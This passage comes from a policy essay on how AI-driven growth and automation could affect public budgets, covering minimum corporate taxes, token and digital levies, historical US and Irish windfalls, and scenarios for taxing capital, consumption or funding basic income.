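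More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 to limit the benefit of this practice. Under their global minimum tax, multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. If a company pays less in one country, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If the country doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it, and if neither does, countries where the group has other subsidiaries can.

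The United States withdrew in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-ups, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. Under a compromise that followed in January 2026, groups with an American parent no longer face top-up taxes from the parent's home country or from countries where they have other subsidiaries, as Wolters Kluwer's *Side-by-Side as discordant constitutional element* explains. Only the United States qualified for this exemption when the deal took effect, according to the accounting network RSM.

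Domestic top-up taxes remain in place, and the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* calls them "a primary mechanism" for protecting local tax bases. But the revenue goes to the country where the company records the profit, not the one where its customers live. If an American AI company records €100 million of profit from French customers in Ireland, Ireland collects at least €15 million and France gets nothing. Ireland expects €5 billion from the 15% rate next year, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, according to Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026).

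If the low-tax country has no top-up tax, France can no longer collect the difference from an American group. American rules still apply, but they let a company average its taxes across countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. Zorka Milin, a campaigner for corporate transparency, told the International Bar Association that the compromise "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. The OECD will finish a review of the arrangement by 2029, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

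The minimum tax therefore makes profit shifting less rewarding but does little for a country that mainly buys AI. Even a country that collected the full 15% would tax those profits at less than half the EU's average rate on wages.

### Taxing AI where people use it

European governments could instead charge AI companies according to where their customers are. This would be a new tax, but it could keep more of the gain in Europe.

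Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models read and write, and many companies bill customers by the token. The AI company would pay a percentage of each bill to the government of the country where the customer uses the model. With a 10% tax, a company that bills $1 would owe 10 cents, even if it ran the model in another country.

AI companies might under-report how much customers use their models, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check. A cloud company would first test the reported figures from outside, then fall back on typical use for that kind of model, and inspect the system only as a last resort. These checks would not work for a business that runs a model on its own computers, a problem Irwin and colleagues leave for further research.

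A more basic weakness is that the proposal would tax only final consumers. Irwin and colleagues chose this to avoid distorting AI development and discouraging investment in AI infrastructure, but it means the online shop would pay no token tax on the service that replaced its staff. The tax would fall mainly on households' own use of AI, such as chatbot subscriptions, on which EU countries already charge VAT. That makes it a poor replacement for lost tax on wages. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a tax on AI companies' revenue, which could also cover sales to businesses but would make productive uses of AI more expensive.

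It's also unclear who would end up paying the tax. If competition keeps profits low, AI companies will probably raise their prices, and European customers will pay most of the tax. If a few companies make exceptional profits, their foreign owners may pay more of it. Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to model this.

The EU is considering a broader levy for its 2028–2034 budget. Companies would pay 3% of their net turnover from digital services such as advertising if they had at least €50 million of such turnover in the EU and more than €750 million worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). A turnover tax is hard to avoid by moving profits, but it takes a larger share of profit from low-margin companies. A company with a 10% profit margin would lose 30% of its profit, while one with a 40% margin would lose 7.5%.

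The levy might raise up to €25 billion a year, according to Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026). That is just over 0.1% of the EU's GDP, compared with the deterioration of about 0.8% in the benchmark scenario. The money would go to the EU's own budget, so national governments would benefit only through lower contributions to it. Negotiators aim to discuss the detailed law in 2027. The United States could threaten retaliation again if the levy fell mostly on American companies.

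## What earlier booms did for public budgets

Growth improves a government's finances only if the government keeps much of the gain instead of spending it or cutting taxes. The United States kept most of the gain for three decades after the Second World War, but did so for only a few years around 2000. Ireland has had a large tax windfall since about 2021 but is saving a shrinking share of it.

### Growing out of the war debt

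US debt fell from 106% of GDP in 1946 to 23% in 1974. Many economists credit growth for the decline. Paul Krugman, for example, wrote in 2012 that the country never repaid its war debt, but that the debt mattered less as the economy grew.

Acalin and Ball (2023), in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, tested this account by removing three other influences on the debt ratio. One was the primary surplus, which averaged 1.1% of GDP from 1947 to 1974. Another was a cap on interest rates, which the Federal Reserve kept from 1942 to 1951 to make the war cheaper to finance. The third was inflation that lenders had not expected. Prices rose an average of 7.1% a year in the five years to mid-1951, so a bond that paid 2.5%, the highest rate the cap allowed, lost more than 4% of its buying power each year.

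Acalin and Ball started from the actual debt in 1946 and recalculated the debt-to-GDP ratio year by year with the primary balance at zero. They kept actual GDP but replaced actual interest rates with estimates of what lenders would have charged if rates had not been capped and lenders had known future inflation.

| Debt, % of GDP | 1946 | 1974 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 106 | 23 | 97 |
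| No primary surpluses or deficits | 106 | 40 | 53 |
| Undistorted interest rates | 106 | 51 | 123 |
| Both changes | 106 | 74 | 84 |

Growth above undistorted interest rates therefore explains only 32 points of the 83-point fall in the debt ratio. Primary surpluses explain 17 and distorted interest rates 28. The remaining 6 come from surpluses and distorted rates together, because without the surpluses there would have been more debt for inflation to erode.

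The 32 points understate the importance of growth. From 1947 to 1979 the economy grew by 3.5% a year after inflation, while the undistorted real interest rate averaged 2.3%. Without any growth, interest at that rate would have nearly doubled the debt ratio by 1974. Most of the growth offset interest, and only the gap of about one percentage point between the two rates reduced the ratio. From 1980 to 2022 growth averaged 2.6%, slightly below the undistorted rate of 2.8%, so there was no gap to reduce the ratio. If AI raises interest rates by as much as it raises growth, it will not widen the gap between them.

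Post-war governments kept the budget gains from growth. Acalin and Ball describe a strong political consensus for budget restraint in the 1950s and 1960s. Under today's baseline, primary deficits exceed 2% of GDP for the next thirty years, so matching the post-war record would require a primary balance more than 3% of GDP better each year than the baseline.

The help from interest rates would be even harder to repeat. The Federal Reserve is now committed to low inflation, and lenders can react to inflation sooner because the government replaces old bonds at current rates much faster. The average dollar of federal debt was 4.4 years old in 1951, compared with 2.2 years in 2022.

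### The surpluses of the late 1990s

The internet boom is a closer parallel to AI. Productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster than its long-run trend from 1995 to 2005, Riedl notes in Reason. The federal deficit fell from $290 billion in 1992 to $107 billion in 1996, according to the Dallas Fed. By 2000 the budget had a surplus of more than $235 billion, *Budget Policy and Fiscal Risk* reports. Debt held by the public fell from nearly 50% of GDP to below 35%.

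Congress had begun to reduce the deficit before the boom. CBO estimated that the 1990 budget law would reduce deficits by nearly $500 billion over five years. The law capped discretionary spending and set a "pay-as-you-go" rule that required Congress to offset any tax cut or benefit increase with a tax increase or benefit cut. A 1993 law added a new top income tax bracket and saved more than $400 billion over five years. It passed the House by two votes and the Senate by the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The 1997 laws saved less and included tax cuts, such as lowering the top capital gains rate from 28% to 20%.

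Elmendorf, Liebman and Wilcox (2001), in *Fiscal Policy and Social Security Policy During the 1990s*, found that the budget balance from 1994 to 2000 was a total of $2.6 trillion better than CBO had projected in January 1993, and that changes in law accounted for a third of the difference. The three economists, all of whom had worked for the Clinton administration, consider that share a lower bound because it gives politicians no credit for leaving the surpluses alone. It also leaves out the 1990 law, which CBO had already included in its projection.

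The other two-thirds came from faster growth, slower health spending and a surge in tax receipts that growth alone could not explain. Income tax receipts rose from 7.8% of GDP in 1994 to a record 10.3% in 2000, then fell to 7.0% in 2004, the lowest level in more than fifty years. In a CBO paper, *Sources of the Growth and Decline in Individual Income Tax Revenues*, Seibert (2008) separated the causes. The table shows the change in income tax owed, in percentage points of GDP. It uses calendar years, so the totals differ slightly from the change in receipts.

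| Cause | 1994–2000 | 2000–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and other current income grew faster or slower than GDP | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Capital gains | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Other taxable income | +0.2 | 0 |
| Bracket creep | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Distribution of income and other factors | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Tax laws | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.4 | −2.9 |

The stock market affected more than the capital gains row, because many companies paid staff partly in share options, and the profit on these options counts as wages. This is one reason the best-paid 0.5% of earners increased their share of all wages from 6% to just over 9%. But options raised total revenue by less than they raised income tax, because companies could deduct the same amounts from their taxable profits.

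Bracket creep in the 1990s was also much larger than in CBO's growth scenario, where thirty years of faster productivity growth add only 0.14% of GDP to revenue. One reason is that taxable personal income grew faster than GDP. An AI boom with similar income growth could bring in more tax than CBO expects, at least for a while.

Forecasters underestimated the surge and then assumed that much of it would last. According to *Why were revenues higher that expected in 1997?*, revenue that year exceeded a forecast CBO made three months into the fiscal year by $72 billion, mainly because of capital gains. Between January 1998 and January 2001, CBO raised its forecast of annual productivity growth by nearly one percentage point. By then it was projecting surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over ten years, enough to eliminate the net debt in 2009.

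CBO also estimated how large an immediate and permanent tax increase or spending cut would be needed to keep the debt ratio from rising over 75 years. The estimate fell from 5.4% of GDP in May 1996 to 0.8% in October 2000. This is the best precedent for optimism about AI, since a boom and a few budget laws removed most of a long-term gap in under five years. But the improvement was only a projection, and the surpluses ended in 2001.

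### How the surpluses ended

Share prices began to fall in 2000, a recession followed in 2001, and Congress passed large tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. Realised capital gains, meaning profits on assets that investors had sold, fell from 6.6% of GDP in 2000 to 2.6% in 2002. The government was back in deficit in 2002, partly because it also spent more after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Tax laws account for almost half of the fall in income tax relative to GDP, and the rest would have happened without them. Seibert's figures imply that, without any new tax laws, income tax in 2004 would still have been higher than in 1994 by 1.1% of GDP, so about 40% of the increase during the boom would have survived the crash. Tax cuts worth about 1.5% of GDP more than offset that gain.

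The Daily Economy blames voters. In the 2000 presidential election, Al Gore proposed using part of the surplus to pay down debt but lost to George W. Bush, who preferred tax cuts and new spending. One very close election is weak evidence that voters punish fiscal restraint, especially since Gore won more votes nationwide. The tax cuts are better evidence of how a projected surplus affects politics.

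Before 2001, politicians had shown some restraint. President Clinton argued that the government should "save Social Security first", and in 1999 both parties accepted the goal of balancing the budget without counting Social Security's surplus. Elmendorf and colleagues think this strategy allowed hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, to be used to pay down debt, though the "trillions" depended on surpluses that never arrived. But Congress had already raised the spending caps sharply in late 2000, before the 2001 tax cut.

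### Taxes that follow share prices

An AI boom would probably make tax receipts volatile again, because share prices reflect profits that AI companies have yet to earn. Taxable gains also rise and fall much more than prices do in percentage terms. Suppose an investor paid $100 for shares that are now worth $150. If the price falls 12%, to $132, the gain falls 36%, from $50 to $32.

Share prices fell by similar amounts in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that the main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors who bought years ago may still have large gains. Any loss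 of revenue will appear mostly from April 2027, when investors pay much of the tax on their 2026 gains.

If capital gains revenue fell as much relative to GDP as it did between 2000 and 2004, the government would lose about 0.6% of GDP a year. That is a quarter of the budget improvement that Auerbach and Gale say is needed to keep debt near its present level. A government can borrow to cover such a loss for a few years. The greater danger is that it treats peak receipts as permanent and commits to tax cuts or benefits it cannot afford later.

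### Ireland's corporate tax windfall

In Ireland, a few very profitable companies pay for a large part of the national budget. Many American multinationals record profits there, and corporation tax raised almost €33 billion in 2025, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). That is 24% of the €137 billion in total tax revenue reported in The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). It is also nearly 10% of modified national income, a measure that removes much of the distortion multinationals cause in Irish statistics. In the United States, corporate income tax raises about 1.2% of GDP.

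*More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026) estimates that three companies paid 46% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024, or about €13 billion. The Irish Times identifies them as Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly (*US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%*, 2026). The estimate is rough because the companies do not publish what their Irish subsidiaries pay. If the three paid half as much, the government would lose about €6.5 billion a year, three-quarters of its expected surplus for 2026.

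AI could raise or lower these receipts. Cronin, an economist at the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, which monitors the government's budget, warns that the largest technology companies are investing heavily in AI without knowing whether it will pay off. So far receipts have kept rising, reaching a record €10.8 billion in November 2026, helped by strong technology earnings and the new 15% minimum rate, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026).

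Most countries could not copy Ireland, because much of the profit it taxes comes from sales in other countries. But how Ireland handled the money is relevant to any government that receives an AI windfall. In 2024 it created two funds to save risky receipts instead of spending them, one for future costs such as ageing and one for infrastructure and climate projects. The table shows forecasts from the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026). The last row also includes additions to the Social Insurance Fund, which pays for state pensions and other benefits.

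| € billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget surplus | 9 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Balance without the windfall | −11 | −13 | −17 | −20 | −21 |
| Planned additions to savings funds | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 |

The government plans to add €75 billion to the funds over five years but expects surpluses of only about €31 billion, so it will have to borrow some of the money. If a government borrows €10 billion and puts it in a fund, it is no richer unless the fund earns more than the loan costs. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council told the finance minister in August that the contributions should continue but the government should run larger surpluses to pay for them.

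The surpluses are small because spending has grown quickly. Net spending, which counts tax cuts as well as new spending, has grown by an average of 10% a year since 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026). The government plans further growth of more than 7% a year until 2030, although the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council thinks the economy can sustain only about 5%. Overruns account for almost 30% of the rise in spending since the 2024 budget.

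Still, Ireland has saved part of the windfall. Its surplus equalled 37% of corporation tax receipts in 2022 and 34% in 2025, though the Council expects this share to fall to 13% by 2030. Debt minus financial assets should fall from 41% of modified national income in 2025 to 30% in 2030. Ireland will be in a far stronger position than most of Europe if the profits keep coming, but it will have a large deficit and years of spending commitments to reverse if they stop.

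### Whether rules can hold a windfall

The Irish funds have a design flaw. The law sets how much the government must put in but does not limit its other spending, so the government can borrow to meet the requirement. The American rules of the 1990s limited spending and tax cuts directly, and Elmendorf and colleagues think the rules probably helped to improve the budget. But they were easiest to defend while the deficit was large, and Congress loosened them once there was a surplus to spend.

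The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council wants Ireland to write its own budget rule into law. One option is to limit growth in net spending to the economy's sustainable growth rate. Suppose a government spends €100 billion a year, its economy can sustainably grow by 5% a year, and rising AI profits bring in an extra €10 billion. Under the rule, net spending can rise to €105 billion whether or not the windfall arrives. The windfall goes into the surplus, so the government has no windfall-funded commitments to reverse if the profits disappear.

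The United States would need a rule of this kind more than a savings fund. It runs a deficit of about 6% of GDP, so it has no surplus to save. Most of the improvement that Dynan and colleagues project comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. To keep that gain, Congress would have to hold spending down for thirty years, far longer than the caps of the 1990s lasted.

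## Public budgets if AI does most of the work

In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI adds one percentage point a year to TFP growth, and after thirty years GDP is 35% larger than it would otherwise be. People who expect AI to take over most jobs expect much faster growth. The US economy would take about sixty years to triple at the 1.8% a year that CBO projects, but less than twelve at 10%. An economy growing at 10% a year could easily afford today's public services, but supporting people who no longer earn wages would be harder.

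### How soon it might happen

The most aggressive recent forecast comes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI helps with the research.

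Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated him, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

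In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly. They give no dates.

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do and give no figures for GDP. Both sides could be right, because AI might be able to do every office job by 2028 while most companies, and therefore tax receipts, take many more years to change. In Jones and Tonetti's model (*Past Automation and Future A.I*, 2026), explosive growth takes decades to arrive even if machines eventually do everything, because the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the whole economy.

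### An economy three times as large

Suppose a country has GDP of 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. The government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 21, and it spends 23. AI then triples GDP, after inflation, while total wages halve to 30.

| | Today | GDP triples | GDP quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Capital income | 40 | 270 | 370 |
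| Revenue | 21 | 48 | 63 |
| Today's public spending plus lost wages | 23 | 53 | 53 |
| Balance | −2 | −5 | +10 |
| Cost if public spending and workers' incomes grow with GDP | 23 | 219 | 302 |
| Balance | −2 | −171 | −239 |

If GDP triples, the government collects 48, about twice what it spends today. Replacing the lost wages costs 30 on top of current spending, which leaves the budget 5 short, or less than 2% of the new GDP. If GDP quadruples and wages stay at 30, revenue covers current spending and the lost wages with 10 left over. The budget breaks even at a GDP of about 333.

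The shortfall of 5 is slightly pessimistic, because workers used to pay a quarter of their lost 30 in wages as tax. Restoring their take-home pay would cost only 22.5, leaving the budget with a small surplus even if GDP only tripled.

The assumption that wages halve may also be too gloomy. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that wages can rise while labour's share of output falls. In their model, automation raises wages until the labour share falls to a level that depends on capital per worker, then lowers them. If total wages stayed at 60 while GDP tripled, the government would collect 51 and have no lost wages to replace.

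A large enough AI-driven boom could keep public services at today's level and protect people's old incomes without higher tax rates.

### Keeping up with the economy

The conclusion reverses if public services and workers' incomes are to grow as fast as GDP. When GDP triples, public services would cost 69, already more than the 48 the government collects. Workers' incomes would have to rise from 60 to 180, and wages would provide only 30 of that, so the government would have to pay the other 150. To cover the total of 219, it would have to tax capital at about 78%.

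Faster growth does not help. With GDP at 400, the required tax rate is about 80%. As capital takes nearly all income, revenue falls towards 15% of GDP, the tax rate on capital, while the commitments remain a much larger share of GDP at any growth rate.

A standard between these two would give people part of the gain. If GDP quadrupled, today's tax rates would pay for a rise of about 12% in both public services and workers' incomes. If GDP grew tenfold, both could slightly more than double. Many people would accept a doubling, since it would make them much richer than they are now. Others would find that their incomes bought plenty of machine-made goods but not a house in a popular neighbourhood, where they would have to bid against the owners of capital.

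### Whether capital takes everything

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that capital's share of income will approach 100% once machines can do all work. In rich countries, that share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, which they attribute to tools needing workers to use them. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, each one brings its owner less income and the people who use them earn more. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so their owners would eventually receive nearly all income.

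That income would go to few people. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. The rich also save a larger share of their income and can buy into private companies that small investors cannot. Without wages to narrow the gap, these advantages would compound across generations.

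Jones argued in earlier work with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones that capital's share of income may settle below 100% even if automation never stops. For example, a restaurant might use a robot to cook while its diners insist on a human waiter. If the robot's cost per meal falls from $10 to $1 and the waiter still costs $10, labour's share of the cost rises from half to more than 90%. Automating more tasks moves income towards capital, but cheaper machines move it back towards the people who do the remaining tasks.

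In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, people's tasks dwindle but never disappear, and capital's share of income stays at about a third. If a fixed set of tasks always needs people, capital's share falls to zero. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines take over every task. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as very preliminary, and their scenarios span centuries, so the results are a poor guide to the next decade's budgets.

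If GDP triples from 100 to 300 and capital receives a third of it, wages rise to 200 and the government collects 65. Public services that keep pace with GDP cost 69, so the deficit is a little over 1% of GDP, smaller than today's, and workers need no replacement income.

Trammell and Patel accept this logic as long as some important work still needs people, but they doubt that any will. People may still prefer human waiters, teachers or priests, but nobody knows whether they would spend a large part of their income on these services.

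### Who would have the power to tax

A government that depends on taxing capital needs enough political power to do it. According to one theory, democracy spread because industry made workers indispensable, which gave them the means to demand a vote. If AI makes workers dispensable, they could lose that influence, and a ruling elite with robotic soldiers would need popular support less.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive AI doing most of the work, though not by default. They argue that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can cause destruction, and that AI might spread the destructive kind widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. They also argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work, and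 voters tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than pay.

### Taxing what people buy

If wages shrink, governments need another tax base. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes taxing consumption for as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, a period it calls stage 1.

They show why raising the tax rate on work would fail:

*maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)*

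Here ε measures how much people cut back on work when the government taxes it. If ε is 0.5, a government could collect at most 46% of GDP from a labour share of 60%. From a labour share of 10%, as in the economy that tripled, it could collect at most 9.5% of GDP, and only with a tax rate of about 95%.

People who live on their wealth also pay a consumption tax, and if the rate stays constant, the tax does not reduce the return on saving. Suppose someone has $100 and faces a 25% sales tax. The $100 buys goods worth $80 now. If the person saves it for a year at 10% interest, the resulting $110 buys goods worth $88, which is 10% more. A 25% tax on the interest would instead cut the return to 7.5%.

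Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all US taxes, including state and local ones. Something priced at $100 before tax would cost $137.50. Many Americans already save in retirement accounts that postpone or waive tax on the returns, so the change would be less radical than it sounds. But a sudden switch would in effect be a one-off tax on existing wealth, and it would hurt retired people who had already paid income tax on their savings and would be taxed again when they spent them.

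Consumption taxes are often seen as hard on the poor, who spend most of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood would use the revenue to pay everyone the same amount. Today, economists worry that heavy taxes with generous payments discourage work. If AI does most of the work, that concern shrinks, and the main limits on the tax rate become evasion and people doing things for themselves to avoid the tax. Where those limits keep the rate low, Korinek and Lockwood would also tax ordinary capital income. They would tax land, monopoly profits and unique datasets too, because taxes on exceptional returns need not deter investment.

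Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing robots and computer chips at this stage. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), their plain-language account, they compare such a tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis. The advice also follows from standard tax theory, which favours taxing final purchases over taxing the machines used in production.

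### When AI companies reinvest nearly everything

In Korinek and Lockwood's stage 2, the extreme case mentioned earlier in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of what they earn, consumption taxes may also fail to raise enough revenue. A company that earns $100 billion and immediately deducts $95 billion of new equipment would pay only about $1 billion in tax at a 21% rate. It would employ almost nobody, so there would be almost no wages to tax, and its few owners would already buy everything they want, so higher profits would not increase their taxable spending.

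In the economy that tripled, the government needs 53 to pay for today's services and replace lost wages. If households buy goods worth 200, a consumption tax of about 27% raises that much. If owners reinvest so much that households buy only 80, the rate has to be 66%, even though GDP is the same.

Korinek and Lockwood conclude that if AI did most of the work, governments would have to tax AI capital itself. They compare taxing it to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting less now leaves more to cut later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. In a variant where people are less willing to wait for their share of fast growth, the best rate is about 11%.

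These rates apply to the whole stock of capital, so they are much higher than they look. Suppose AI capital of 1,000 grows to 1,200 in a year. A 4% tax takes 48, or 24% of the growth, while an 11% tax takes 132, or 66%. The lower tax lets the capital grow by about 15% a year instead of 7%, so it raises more revenue than the higher tax from the fifteenth year on, and the choice between them depends on how long people can wait for that revenue.

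The model assumes that the government can always collect the tax. Trammell and Patel explain why that may be difficult. Investors can shift their capital toward low-tax countries by making new investments there. If returns are 5% a year, a low-tax country would have twice as much of their capital as a high-tax one after about a decade. If returns are 100%, this would take a year. Robot factories could also operate almost anywhere, since they would not need local workers.

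A tax haven could grow large enough to threaten the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore want a worldwide progressive tax on capital, though they admit that fast growth would make it harder for countries to agree on one. Land and natural resources cannot be moved abroad, but they account for only about 5% of global income, so taxing them could not replace a capital tax.

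In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) found it hard to keep track of the many separate questions in their essay, such as how easily machines replace workers and who really pays a tax. Separating them matters for policy because a government can need revenue from capital without needing to limit inequality, in which case a much lower tax may be enough.

A country that imports its AI could face the stage 2 problem early. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note that it makes no difference for inequality within a country whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems keep the gains, because residents do not receive the income in either case.

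### Basic income or a share of the machines

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum, whether or not they work. Paying $15,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $5.1 trillion, which is about 16% of GDP and nearly as much as the federal government collected in fiscal 2026. Funding all of it with a new consumption tax would require a rate of about 24%, on top of existing taxes. Someone who spent $40,000 a year would pay $9,600 in that tax and receive $15,000, so the net cost to taxpayers would be much smaller than $5.1 trillion.

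Growth would make the same payment much easier to afford. In the worked example, the payment is 16% of the original GDP of 100, or 16. If GDP triples, government revenue is 48, enough to cover the payment and today's public spending with 9 left over. But the payment replaces only about half of the lost wages, and some of it goes to people who lost nothing. If the payment grew with GDP, to $45,000 a person, it would take all the revenue, leaving nothing for public services.

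Public ownership would give people part of the capital income directly. A government could hold shares in a wealth fund and spend the returns on services or benefits, or it could put shares into an account for each person, which is called universal basic capital. If the workers in the tripled economy owned 11% of all capital, their investments would earn the missing 30, so the government would not have to replace their wages. Its revenue would then be 25 more than it spends on services today. The workers would have to own about 56% of all capital for their incomes to keep pace with GDP.

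Korinek and Lockwood value government-owned shares mainly as insurance. Returns would rise if AI took over the economy, just as revenue from taxes on wages collapsed, and would be modest if AI fell short of expectations. The US government would have to borrow to buy the shares, and their prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI. A fund that bought at those prices would do unusually well only if AI exceeded expectations.

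A fund that bought only publicly traded shares might also miss the best investments, because it would own little of the newest AI businesses. Trammell and Patel report that private companies hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

People could spend their accounts and then have no wages to rebuild them, so Trammell and Patel suggest that withdrawals might need a limit. A national fund avoids this risk but concentrates economic power in the state. Growiec and colleagues think either basic capital or a basic income is likely to reduce inequality lastingly, provided that the basic income is paid for by capital taxes and rises with capital income.

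### Which of these are higher taxes?

Basic income is a spending programme, so whether it requires higher taxes depends on how the government pays for it. Whether an ownership scheme requires them depends on how the government gets the shares.

| Measure | Does it raise taxes? |
|---|---|
| Basic income paid from growth at today's rates | No |
| Consumption tax that replaces taxes on work | It is a new tax, but the total need not rise |
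| Consumption tax added to existing taxes | Yes |
| Annual tax on AI capital | Yes |
| Shares bought with borrowed money | No, but taxpayers bear any losses |
| Shares that companies must hand over | Yes, in effect |
| Shares or profits that companies give voluntarily | No |

A compulsory transfer of company shares to the public counts as a tax because it costs the owners money. If a company has to give the public a tenth of its shares, existing owners lose a tenth of its future profits, just as they would if the government took a tenth of their holdings. Windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to share exceptional profits, are not taxes, but a government cannot plan a pension system around them.

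Growth could therefore pay for today's services and protect people's old incomes without higher taxes, if it were large enough and the government could still tax capital. Once people expect their incomes to keep pace with the economy, the government needs either much higher taxes on capital or consumption, or large public shareholdings acquired before the boom. Past governments chose new taxes, and Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that they introduced the modern income tax and later the value-added tax in response to major changes in the economy, and that such responses sometimes came late.
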